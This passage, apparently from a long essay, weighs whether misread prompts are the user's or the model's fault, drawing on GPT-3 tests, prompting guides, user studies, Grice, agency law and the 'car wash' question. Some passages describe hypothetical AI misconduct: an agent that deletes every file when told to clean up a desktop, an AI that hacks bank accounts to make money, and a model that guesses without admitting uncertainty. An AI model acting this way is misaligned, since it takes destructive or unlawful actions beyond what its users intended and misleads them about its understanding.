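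The errors about the muses and the hot dog stand are what one would expect if GPT-3 was relying on superficial clues, but three errors can't establish that it was. A defender of GPT-3 could reply that a better prompt would get better answers. One commenter showed this with someone else's list of questions, using a setting that generates twenty answers and keeps the most probable. GPT-3 then did much better, though it still dismissed the question of whether ten elephants would fit in a Tesla. But a defender can give this reply after every failure, so it can't show that any particular user was careless.

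A further difficulty with blaming the user here is that people who ask nonsensical questions in earnest can't warn the model, because they don't know that the questions are nonsense. Lacker and Hofstadter did know, and could have warned GPT-3. The only nonsense question that got past Sabeti's prompt was how to calculate the volume of a square, which people really do ask.

### What developers ask of users

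In 2020 people learned to write prompts mostly by trial and error. Developers now publish manuals, which strengthens the case that users are at fault, because users are easier to blame when they could have followed published advice.

In a 2025 guide to its Claude 4 models, Anthropic told customers that it had trained them to follow instructions more precisely than earlier models, and that customers who liked the old models' "above and beyond" behaviour might now have to ask for it. The current guide, *Prompting best practices*, still tells users who want more than the task strictly requires to request it "rather than relying on the model to infer this from vague prompts". It compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who doesn't yet know how the office works. It also suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because a prompt that would confuse the colleague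 will confuse Claude too.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that the model takes prompts literally, particularly at lower effort settings, and "does not infer requests you didn't make". A user who wants a format applied to every section therefore has to say so. Anthropic considers this literalness an advantage for people who have tuned their prompts carefully and want predictable results.

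Anthropic's July 2026 post *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* makes perhaps the best modern argument for the user's responsibility. Its writer, who programs with Claude, compares the prompt to a map and the actual job to the territory. When the map leaves something out, Claude has to guess what the user wants. The writer says Fable is the first model where the quality of the work depends on the writer's own ability to clear up these unknowns. If that's right, users become responsible for a larger share of the remaining failures as models improve.

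Users' share of the failures can rise without their prompts getting worse. Suppose that the model misread the prompt in 80 of 100 failures, and the user left out information in the other 20. If a new model cuts the misreadings to 5, the users' share rises from 20% to 80%, although they are writing the same prompts.

The manuals are also of limited help to ordinary users. Much of their advice is for people who build software on the models. *Prompting best practices* links to nine further guides for particular models, and the advice changes between them. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a brief instruction now works as well as a long list, and detailed instructions written for earlier models can make the results worse. A user who carefully followed last year's advice may have to undo some of it.

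An application's builder partly controls how literally a model reads a request. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks, "Can you suggest some changes?" Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted them made. Anthropic offers builders a standing instruction for Claude to infer the most useful action and take it, and another for it to hold back until the user clearly asks for changes. Claude can therefore treat the same request differently in two applications, and the user may never see why. Anthropic's manuals are good evidence of what works with its models, but the company also has an obvious interest in blaming failures on how people use its product.

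### Whether a fuller prompt helps

If users are at fault for leaving out requirements, adding them should solve the problem. Chenyang Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and compiled 20 requirements for each. Some came from prompts already in use. A language model proposed the others by brainstorming or by criticising sample outputs, and three people picked the ones they found important.

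Each prompt in the main experiment stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and the selection rotated from prompt to prompt. This let the researchers compare how often replies met a requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. Scripts and a language model checked the replies, and the language model agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the success rate by 22.6% on average. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. Many instructions in existing prompts were unnecessary, since the models met 65.2% of the requirements from those prompts without being told.

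Unstated requirements were also less stable. When the researchers compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements after an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A user whose prompt stopped working after that update hadn't changed the prompt, so the update caused the failure. Someone who blames users could still say that the prompt had only worked by luck.

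A user who states every requirement may still find that the model misses some of them. The study tested prompts with 1, 5, 10 and 19 requirements. With a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. If each requirement had an independent 85% chance of being met, a reply would meet all 19 about 5% of the time (0.85^19). The requirements probably aren't independent, so this is a rough guide.

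Some of the requirements conflicted with each other, but performance also fell on others with no obvious conflict. For instance, GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. The researchers attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

Longer prompts did not reliably help either. OpenAI's automatic prompt improver made the travel prompts about four times as long, and Llama's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 79.8%. A method that searched for the best set of requirements to include raised accuracy by 3.8% on average and made the prompts more than 40% shorter. But it needed an automatic check for every requirement and repeated trials on sample inputs. A company that runs a travel adviser could do this, but hardly anyone would do it to plan a week in China.

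*What Prompts Don't Say* points out, however, that underspecification is a smaller problem for individual users like that traveller, who usually need only one satisfactory reply and can add what was missing after a bad one. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, but its main experiment used GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini, which are old by now, and newer models may well cope better with long lists.

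The 98.7% figure is the best evidence in the study for blaming the user. If someone knows the one requirement that matters to them but leaves it out, one more sentence would very probably have prevented the failure. But one of the travel requirements was to mention visa rules, and a traveller who doesn't know they might need a visa won't think to ask for a reminder.

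## The case that the model is at fault

People who blame the model expect it to work out what a user needs, as a good travel agent mentions visas even if the customer doesn't ask. They have two arguments. The first is that a reader who understands what words mean doesn't depend on exact phrasing, so a model that does has a defect. The second is that people routinely write odd and incomplete prompts, so a product made for people has to handle them. These arguments are separate because a model could understand very little and still handle such prompts, or understand a good deal and handle them badly.

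### The recast grape-juice question

Marcus and Davis expected GPT-3's defenders to reword the failed prompts until it answered correctly, so they did this themselves with the grape-juice prompt. The version that GPT-3 got right opened with a notice that some of the actions in the questions had serious consequences and others were perfectly fine, and it offered a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one.

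In their MIT Technology Review article, Marcus and Davis warned against concluding from this that GPT-3 had known about grape juice all along and had been confused by the wording. They thought GPT-3 had no trouble with wording but had almost no sense of how words relate to the world. In their view, it wrote "You are now dead" because something like that often follows "So you drink it", and it never inferred that grape juice is a drink. A commenter on the programmers' forum concluded more generally that prompt construction would matter less to a model with real understanding.

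The grape-juice prompt is a poor example of this, because the researchers changed more than the phrasing. Their original is a story that stops just after someone drinks something, with no question about whether the drink is safe. People would also respond differently to an unfinished story and a safety quiz. The new version also made the task easier by mentioning that an action might be harmless and leaving only two answers, so a blind guess would be right half the time. This makes the correct answer weak evidence for the optimist too. A paired test, with two nearly identical questions that have different right answers, would have shown more. If GPT-3 had also called the drink safe with bleach in place of the grape juice, its correct answer about the grape juice would not have been evidence for the optimist at all.

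People depend on phrasing as well. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise would save nobody. 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% of another group chose it when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. Presumably everyone in both groups knew what "save" and "die" mean. A reader can therefore understand the words and still be swayed by the phrasing, so the argument from phrasing fails in its general form.

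A narrower case against the model still holds. Psychologists regard that reversal as a flaw in human judgment, so the fact that people show it too doesn't excuse the model entirely. Some of GPT-3's sensitivity also had no human counterpart, such as the stray blank space that spoiled its subtraction in the jury prompt. It seems fair to blame the model when its answer changes with a detail, like a trailing space, that wouldn't alter what a competent reader takes the prompt to be asking. Turning a story into a quiz does alter that, so the answer ought to change.

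### Choosing a wording without knowing the answer

Marcus and Davis made a better, more practical argument when they complained that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. They knew that grape juice is harmless, so they could keep rewording the prompt until GPT-3 agreed. Someone who doesn't know whether a mixture is safe might get "dead" from one wording and "safe" from another, and couldn't tell which to believe. The blogger's proposal that testers ask whether any prompt works is a sensible way to find out what GPT-3 had learned, but it doesn't help a person who needs the answer.

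A user could ask in several ways and go with the majority answer. If each wording independently had a 60% chance of getting the right answer, the majority of five would be right about 68% of the time. With a 45% chance, it would be right only about 41% of the time, so the method makes things worse when each wording is more likely to fail than succeed. The user can't tell which case applies. Repeated asking is also tiring. *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), a study of everyday ChatGPT users, found that going back and forth often improved the output but took time and mental effort. Participants were more often uncertain about unfamiliar subjects such as aerospace engineering, especially when they knew too little to judge whether a response was accurate.

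Some advice on wording works in advance, such as formatting the prompt as a list of questions and answers. A forum commenter tried this with the dry-cleaner question, placing it after a sample question about the day after Tuesday. GPT-3 answered, "They are in the dryer." The commenter thought this reasonable, but another pointed out that a dryer is very different from a dry cleaner's, and a third compared the mistake to a small child's. In the new format, GPT-3 no longer evaded the question but gave a wrong answer. Because the question was clear, that answer is a better reason to blame the model than its earlier reply, "I have a lot of clothes."

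Exact wording may matter less with more recent models, at least for some tasks. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether beginning students struggle to get working code from language models because they lack technical vocabulary or because they don't realise how much information the model needs. The study tested the vocabulary explanation by changing the technical terms in prompts, and concluded that the information mattered more. If a student doesn't say what the program should do with an empty list, for example, better terminology won't supply the missing instruction. The study only covers beginners writing code, so it doesn't establish how sensitive models are to wording in general.

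### Unexpected input

The argument from use doesn't depend on what the model understands. When critics of the 2020 tests called the prompts nonsense, one forum commenter replied that they were merely unexpected, and that unexpected input turns up in any real setting. A prompt might describe something a child or a depressed person did, and somebody might well stir a drink with a cigarette. Another commenter asked whether GPT-3 was therefore useless for any text about life in Russia.

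Later data support the claim that incomplete prompts are normal. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from April and May 2026. A language model read and scored the conversations so that the researchers saw only totals. The most common score for how precisely users worded their requests was 2, on a scale that starts at 1 for vague, high-level goals. Users were somewhat more precise when more was at stake. For each measure, the researchers revised the model's instructions until its labels matched their own on all ten conversations they checked, which is little evidence that the scores are accurate across the full set.

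A defender of the model can reply that some prompts are ambiguous on purpose. Marcus and Davis wrote theirs to be hard. Other people leave a request open because they want to be surprised, such as by asking for the first line of a story without giving a subject. They have no particular reading in mind, so there is none for the model to miss.

This is a good reason not to treat the 2020 prompts as a sample of everyday use, but it doesn't rebut the argument from use, because most unclear prompts are probably not traps. Shao and colleagues found friction, meaning anything that slows the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. The source was hostile intent on the user's part in 0.6% of those conversations and underspecification by the user alone in 18.8%. Anthropic had removed conversations that broke its rules, fewer than 5% of the total, so the true figure for hostile intent may be higher,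 but it would have to be many times higher to approach the figure for underspecification.

### The rude customer-service bot

A forum commenter parodied the defence from genre, which seemed able to excuse any output. The commenter imagined a customer-service bot making performance art by replying "noone cares, go away". In the parody, the company calls this a comment on how capitalism drives an emotional wedge between providers and consumers, and recommends further training on economics journals.

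A fairly simple test is to ask what a competent person in the same position would have written. A competent customer-service worker wouldn't tell the customer to go away, so the company's excuse fails. A competent person continuing the story about the trophies would have ended up with 11, so genre doesn't excuse GPT-3's answer of 15 either. But several of the people whom Surge AI asked to finish the lawyer's story chose the bathing suit, so the same choice by GPT-3 is excusable. Genre is therefore a defence only when a competent person might have written the same thing, and the parody works only against people who ignore that limit.

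The standard depends on what "the same position" means. One commenter said that if somebody ran into his office with these prompts, he would ask what they were doing there. A competent person whose job is to continue a text and a competent person at a help desk can respond to the same prompt quite differently. If a company had put GPT-3 on a help desk in 2020 without further training and it had insulted a customer, the company would have been to blame for giving it the wrong job. The developer of a chat model can't use the excuse that the model was given the wrong job, because it trained the model to answer people. Competent people also make mistakes, including on the car wash question, so the standard can't require a model to be right every time.

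### Norman's doors

The argument from use has a longer history in design. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman discussed doors that people push when they should pull in *The Design of Everyday Things*, first published in 1988. One person who does this may be distracted, but if visitors do it all day, the handle is probably the problem, and a sign saying "pull" is a poor repair. Norman thought that designers should treat repeated errors as faults in the product, and he noticed that people tend to blame themselves instead.

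Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, looked for repeated errors in prompting. They asked ten people who weren't AI experts to use a chatbot design tool to improve a GPT-3 bot that guides a cook through a recipe. The participants tried things as they occurred to them and rarely tested a change systematically. They assumed that what works when instructing a person would work with the bot, so they preferred telling it what to do over giving it examples. They also drew general conclusions from single results, and one failure could persuade them that the bot wasn't capable of something, when the 2020 blogger would have suspected the prompt.

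By Norman's standard, the participants' shared assumptions count against the product. A company that promises people they can talk to its system normally should expect them to do so. The study is small, though, and its participants were writing standing instructions for a bot, which is closer to an application builder's job than to a user's. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) found similar trouble in a larger group of 120 beginning coders at three institutions, who struggled both to write prompts and to edit them after the model's code went wrong.

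Some errors are harder to blame on the product. In a field experiment described in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), participants were given a written question about the funds a firm held to meet its SCR, a capital requirement for insurers. Some left out "SCR" when they typed the question, although it was on the page in front of them, and the application returned figures for both the SCR and another requirement, the MCR. The study recommends more training in writing prompts. A competent colleague who received the shortened question could easily have sent both sets of figures too, though Norman's followers might ask why the application didn't point out that it had found two requirements.

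### Whom users blame

Users often blame themselves, as Norman would have predicted. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports on 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot. When Copilot didn't return what they wanted, they frequently decided they should have written a more specific or more "defensive" prompt. Nearly all had worked out their own strategy for writing prompts, and these strategies often contradicted each other. None mentioned using Microsoft's guidance.

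Studies give mixed results on whom people blame when a chatbot fails someone else. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) showed 28 people fictional conversations in which an AI behaved badly. In one, a user asks for help with a holiday in Hawaii and the AI suggests a hotel inside a volcano and mentions flying dogs. Some participants put part of the blame on the human in every scenario, and the more experienced users often cited poor prompting, though it is hard to see how any request for holiday tips could justify that answer. By contrast, when YouGov asked 18,000 consumers who should make sure that a company's chatbot gives accurate information, only 3% said the customer, while 54% chose the company using the chatbot and 26% chose its developer, Research Live reports. Perhaps people hold companies responsible in principle and then blame the prompt when they look at a particular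 conversation, but the studies asked different people different questions.

A more direct experiment, in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), varied what the user had specified. In one version, a user tells an AI to make money without saying that the method should be legal, and the AI hacks bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 73.7 for blame and the user 49.7. When the user had also ordered the hacking, the AI's average fell to 47.4 and the user's rose to 86.7. So participants blamed the AI more when it had filled a gap in the prompt badly, though they also blamed the user. The story is about a crime, and people may judge an ordinary misreading more gently.

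Users' reactions to a failure also suggest whom they blame. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, a user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a piece of software. When the agent began running installation commands, the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word, evidently seeing nothing wrong with the prompt. The students in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) sent corrections such as "no i mean without using boolean". By saying "no", the student blames ChatGPT, but the rest may well be a requirement the student hadn't mentioned before.

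In the Claude.ai conversations, users who directly corrected a misunderstanding or supplied what was missing got a productive outcome 61.8% of the time. Shao and colleagues found that rewording the same request worked less often, although users may resort to rewording in harder cases. In their model-based classification, the friction came from the model alone in 38.6% of cases, mostly because the task was beyond its abilities, and from the user alone in 19.4%. In the remaining 42.0%, the user typically left something out and the model then misread what was there.

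## The case that the fault is shared

Those mixed failures are hard to blame on one party, so some people conclude that the fault is shared. They see understanding as joint work in which each party has duties, and they blame whoever neglects theirs.

### Grice on cooperation

In an exchange from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk and the other says, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The reply doesn't mention milk, but any competent speaker of English understands that there is none left and that more is coming.

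The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained such inferences by a cooperative principle. People normally contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point, and expect others to do the same. He set out more specific maxims under four headings:

- Quantity: say as much as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
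- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding ambiguity and being brief and orderly.

The person who asked about the milk assumes the remark about the supermarket is relevant and works out how it could be. Grice thought we expect the same cooperation from people who help us with practical jobs. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six.

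Under Grice's maxims, both the user and the model have obligations. A user can say too little by leaving out a requirement, or too much by including extra information, in which, Grice noted, listeners may look for some particular point. Critics of the 2020 tests made much the same complaint about the lawyer's French bathing suit. Grice wasn't sure he needed a separate rule against saying too much, since the maxim of relevance might already cover it.

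Grice also listed ways of failing a maxim, which help to sort evasive answers. A speaker can opt out openly by saying that their lips are sealed, and a plain refusal does the same. A speaker can also face a clash between maxims, when they can't say as much as the listener needs without going beyond their evidence. Hedging is excusable in that case, but not when InstructGPT offered several answers although the context had made one of them clear. A reply that quietly changes the subject is worse than an open refusal, because the user may not notice that the question is still unanswered.

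But Grice was explaining how people get from what someone says to what they mean, not assigning blame. For a time he liked the idea that conversation rests on something like a contract, but it didn't fit quarrels or letters. He also felt that a talker who is irrelevant or obscure has mainly let himself down. That applies to the writer of a careless prompt, who loses mostly their own time, but not to a model that gives an irrelevant reply, because that lets the user down too.

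### The ice skater

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied the joint work directly. They put eight pairs of Stanford students to work with a screen between partners, each student with a copy of the same 12 cards. The cards showed tangram figures, abstract black shapes that look vaguely like people or animals. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

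One director first described a figure as a person ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. By the sixth round, the director just called it "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. Matchers asked for more description in 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last.

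The short descriptions worked because the pairs had already agreed on longer ones. "The ice skater" would have been a poor opening, since another pair might have seen a ballerina in the same figure. The listener's replies also seem to matter, because in earlier experiments that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite, people shortened their descriptions less when talking into a tape recorder.

Older theories assumed that a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that will identify what they mean. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed instead that the speaker and listener try to minimise their combined effort. A speaker may therefore knowingly offer an inadequate phrase and let the listener help repair it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give three reasons: the speaker is short of time, the full description would be too complicated to take in at once, or the speaker doesn't know what the listener will accept. The last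 reason often applies to users of chat models. If they can't tell which details the model needs, a short prompt followed by a correction may be the most efficient way to ask, and it isn't necessarily careless.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also state a principle of mutual responsibility. Before going on, both people try to establish that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. How much understanding is enough depends on what is at stake. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of Don, who is arranging lunch with Michael. If Don hates being stood up in public, he will want strong evidence that Michael is coming, but he will want less if he will be at the restaurant bar anyway.

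According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, the heavier burden usually falls on the listener, who can best judge whether she has understood. This is the strongest point in their paper for mostly blaming the model. But they add that listeners sometimes pretend to understand, because asking a question may offend the speaker or make the listener look incompetent. A chat model that guesses without saying so gives the user the same false impression that it has understood.

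The speaker has more responsibility for being understood when the listener can't reply. A novelist or a broadcaster has what Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call distant responsibility, and must make sure without the audience's help that the audience should be able to understand. Writing a prompt for a base model is much closer to this, since the model just continues the text. So is writing a standing instruction, because the writer isn't there when the model reads it. A user in a chat is closer to the director behind the screen. On this view, Marcus and Davis had a greater duty to write clear prompts for GPT-3 in 2020 than a user of a chat model has now.

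An experiment with eight pairs of students describing shapes can't settle what people and machines owe each other. By the sixth round, each pair also had five rounds of agreement to build on, whereas a new chat starts with none unless the product keeps notes from earlier chats. People used to working with close colleagues may send a model a brief request that relies on shared history when it needs a fuller one.

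### What agency law asks of each side

Agency law covers people, called agents, who act for others, called principals. Brokers and auctioneers are examples of agents. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the American rules. Under that section, an agent may do what the principal's words or conduct call for or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A driver who has to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf. Someone hired to buy rare gaming books for a collector may sign the purchase contract, but not one that also gives up the collector's right to a trial over how the seller bullied him at school.

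The section also defines a reasonable reading. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning counts, however odd it is. Otherwise the agent must read the phrase as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context, what the agent has notice of and the agent's duty of loyalty. In *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), a man called Alan refers to his feet as "my dogs". An assistant who knows this and is asked to find someone to look at Alan's dogs should call a podiatrist. A new assistant who calls a vet has probably done nothing wrong.

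So principals have to make their wishes known, and can't hold an agent to an intention they didn't communicate. Agents have to interpret instructions using what they know about the principal and the job, rather than relying on the literal words alone. Two cases decided under earlier editions of the Restatement show how this applies to ambiguous instructions.

The Supreme Court of Missouri considered an ambiguous order to a stockbroker in *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy* (1978). David Leahy had told his broker to buy 1,000 shares of Occidental Petroleum when the market opened, but trading in the shares had been halted. The broker could order them during the halt, at a pooled price, or wait until trading resumed and buy at the going rate. He ordered during the halt and paid $18¼ a share. By the time Leahy heard, the price had fallen to $16, and he refused to pay. The broker's firm eventually sold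 the shares at $13¼, sued Leahy for the loss of about $5,000, and lost. The court held that the broker should have seen that the instruction had two possible meanings, and that he took the risk by acting without asking. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1970) likewise held that a title company faced with an ambiguity had a duty to call its principal.

In *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (1935), the Supreme Court of Colorado ruled for an agent, Smith, against his principal, a savings association. The association had sent Smith a cheque to pay the taxes on a borrower's property. He paid the overdue taxes but only the current instalments of the paving and sewer charges, and the association sued because it had wanted those charges paid in full. The court found the instructions ambiguous and Smith's reading reasonable. The cheque could not have covered everything, and paying only what was due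 was normal practice in Colorado. Smith had also explained his reading in several letters, and the association had never corrected him. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs would say that the association accepted his reading by letting the conversation go on.

### "Clean up my desktop"

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, mentions an agent that deletes all the files when told to "clean up my desktop". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it, so the legal rule applies to software only by analogy, but the analogy gives a fairly clear answer.

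If the agent has a record that this user says "clean up" to mean "sort everything into folders", it should sort the files. If it has no such record, it should look at the context. A tax return that the user edited this morning is obviously not rubbish. Creating folders is incidental to the job. Deleting everything isn't a reasonable reading of "clean up", so the fault is not the user's, although a longer prompt would have prevented the loss.

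Old installation files are a harder case because some people would want them deleted and others would only want them out of sight. An agent that can see both possibilities is in the broker's position and should ask first, or choose something it can undo. Suppose it lists the files and asks, "Shall I delete these six installers?", and the user agrees. The agent has done what Smith did and received a clearer reply, so if one of the installers turns out to be the user's only copy of a discontinued program, the user bears the loss.

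### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor who later became a judge, proposed a different test for accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Roughly, the cost should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, whether or not that person behaved reasonably.

As an invented example, suppose a model misreads a common phrase once in 50 requests, and each misreading wastes five minutes of the user's time. The average loss is six seconds per request. If typing an explanation takes ten seconds, users would spend more time preventing the misreading than they lose to it. If the developer could fix the problem with 2,000 hours of work and the phrase comes up in ten million requests, the fix takes about 0.7 seconds of work per request, so the developer should make it. The wedding toast is different because a model couldn't learn from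 any amount of training that the groom's first marriage is off limits, but the user could mention it in one sentence.

This test can give a different result from agency law. In the installers case, the user agreed to the deletion and would bear the loss under agency law. But the developer could have had the agent move deleted files to a recycle bin for a month at almost no cost, so the developer may well be responsible under Calabresi's test. I expect most users would rather be able to recover their files than win a dispute over fault.

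The test is hard to apply because nobody has measured most of the burdens involved, and they change. As models get better at noticing what a prompt leaves out, developers can catch omissions with less effort. So even if users' omissions come to cause a larger share of the remaining failures, it doesn't follow that users should be the ones to prevent them.

### What developers say their models should do

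In the October 2025 edition of its public Model Spec, OpenAI wants the model to follow instructions while respecting their "explicit wording and underlying intent". It treats misunderstanding a task as a separate risk from understanding the task but carrying it out badly. The model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

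OpenAI lets context override some of its model's default behaviour. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, it may swear even though the user never mentioned swearing.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving only one word to someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may be too literal, since they may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten, so substantial edits would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the purpose behind a request and the standards a user wouldn't think to mention. For example, if it notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should point it out but not necessarily fix it, and it shouldn't switch to another programming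 language.

Both documents treat working out the user's intent as part of the model's job. OpenAI's passages are mostly about preventing harm, especially when a model can act on a misreading. Askell and colleagues write more about ordinary requests, and their examples include doing too much as well as too little. They call the people Claude acts for its "principals", which is also the term in agency law.

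Neither document shows how the models behave. Both companies admit that their models don't always meet these aims, and Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude Opus 4.8 warns users that the model takes prompts literally. But a company that publishes such aims can't easily put all the blame on a user who relied on the model to infer something obvious.

### Objections

Some people object that a model can't share the fault because it can't bear blame or pay for damage. That is probably right, but the model's share then passes to the developer, or to the application builder if the builder's standing instructions caused the misreading. Such shifts are familiar in law. In the Missouri case, the broker misread the instruction and his firm bore the loss. Rasmusen (2004), who studied mistaken contracts that agents make for their principals, assumed that the agent doesn't carry the risk. A model can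 still be at fault in the senses that don't involve blame, by causing the failure or by reading the prompt worse than a capable person would.

A more serious objection is that "both sides are at fault" can be a way of avoiding a verdict. This is true if it means always splitting the blame equally, but shared duties don't require that. The courts in Missouri and Colorado each expected something of both principals and agents, and each put the whole loss on one side.

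Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a very long conversation with a chat model and asks for a cake recipe at the end, and the recipe contains almonds. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may shorten a long conversation, and that the user may not know which parts the model still has access to. If the allergy was in a part that the model could no longer access, the user did everything one could ask, and the model had no way to take the allergy into account. The developer is at fault, because it could have warned the user.

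Now suppose the allergy belongs to a guest whom the user never mentioned. The user asks for an almond cake and gets a good recipe for one. This time the fault is the user's, because nothing in the request suggested a problem and only the user knew about the guest.

The view is less helpful when both sides neglect something. If a user writes "send the draft to Sam" and the address book has two Sams, the user could have added a surname and the agent could have asked. The Missouri rule puts the loss on the agent's side because the agent could see both names and can't take back an email. The user would still do well to add the surname next time, and no rule here gives the exact proportions of blame.

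People who hold the three positions can agree about most of this and still disagree about a particular prompt. They may disagree about whether a competent reader could have recovered the intent from the words, the setting and general knowledge, and, if not, whether the model should have guessed, asked, hedged or refused. They may also disagree about who supplied the signals that pointed to the wrong reading.

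## The car wash question and whether the intent could be read from the prompt

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user posted a question he had put to four chat assistants. It began, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and ended, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. He was looking for the answer "drive," because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. The post soon reached a programmers' forum, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

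Four days later, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported a larger test, which Wunderlich ran for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Ten runs are not quite enough to show that a model is reliable, since a model that is right 80% of the time would get all ten right about one time in nine.

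IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two camps on social media. Sceptics saw the answers as proof that the models weren't intelligent. One wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test." The other camp blamed the people asking, with comments such as "Stupid and unclear example." A few people thought the model should have asked a clarifying question, but Chris Hay of IBM said such questions would soon get annoying.

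### Whether the question is unclear

The prompt doesn't state the constraint that the car must be at the car wash. It is also ambiguous if a competent reader could think the car is already there. One forum commenter read it that way and said the obvious answer was to walk, because otherwise there would be no reason to ask. This argument has some merit, because people who want their car washed don't normally wonder whether to bring it, so a cooperative listener might look for a situation in which the question makes sense.

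But the commenter's reading has the same problem. If the car is already at the car wash, the user would need a second car to drive there. Another commenter made roughly this point by asking why anyone would then mention driving. The question is a riddle, so neither reading makes it natural, but the reading in which the user has their only car with them needs fewer extra assumptions.

Opper also had a company called Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. The other 28.5% may have pictured the car already at the car wash, or they may have seen "50 meters" and answered without thinking further. They gave no reasons, so we can't tell from the figure whether the prompt is ambiguous. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which was right in seven runs out of ten, answered about as reliably as the average human. But the human figure is the share of people who were right when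 asked once, while GPT-5's is how often a single model was right when asked repeatedly.

The reasons the models gave mostly count against them. The models that answered wrongly wrote that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel, not that the car was already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 is a possible exception. It suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense if the car is already there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash anyway, but still chose walking.

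Jo, an independent researcher, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 more closely, with the distance changed to 100 metres. The model recommended walking in all 20 trials. Jo then ran 20 trials with a profile saying that the user was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway. The model still got only six right. If it had failed because it was unsure where the car was, the profile should have solved the problem.

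A forum commenter had more success by adding to the question itself that the dirty car was in the driveway. Two Claude models that had failed all of Wunderlich's repeated runs then answered correctly, though each was apparently tested only once. So where the fact appears may matter, although a user could reasonably expect a model to use it in either place.

When the model said to walk, Jo asked how the car would get washed, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 trials without a profile or other instructions. A reader who had pictured the car already at the car wash could have defended the first answer. Jo concedes that the follow-up was a leading question, so these corrections are weaker evidence than the trials with the profile.

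### Why "drive" proves little

Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro were two of the 11 models that were right on Wunderlich's first attempt. Their stated reasoning was that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace those calories causes pollution, and that driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. In the ten later runs, Sonar's answers gave the same argument but concluded every time that the user should walk.

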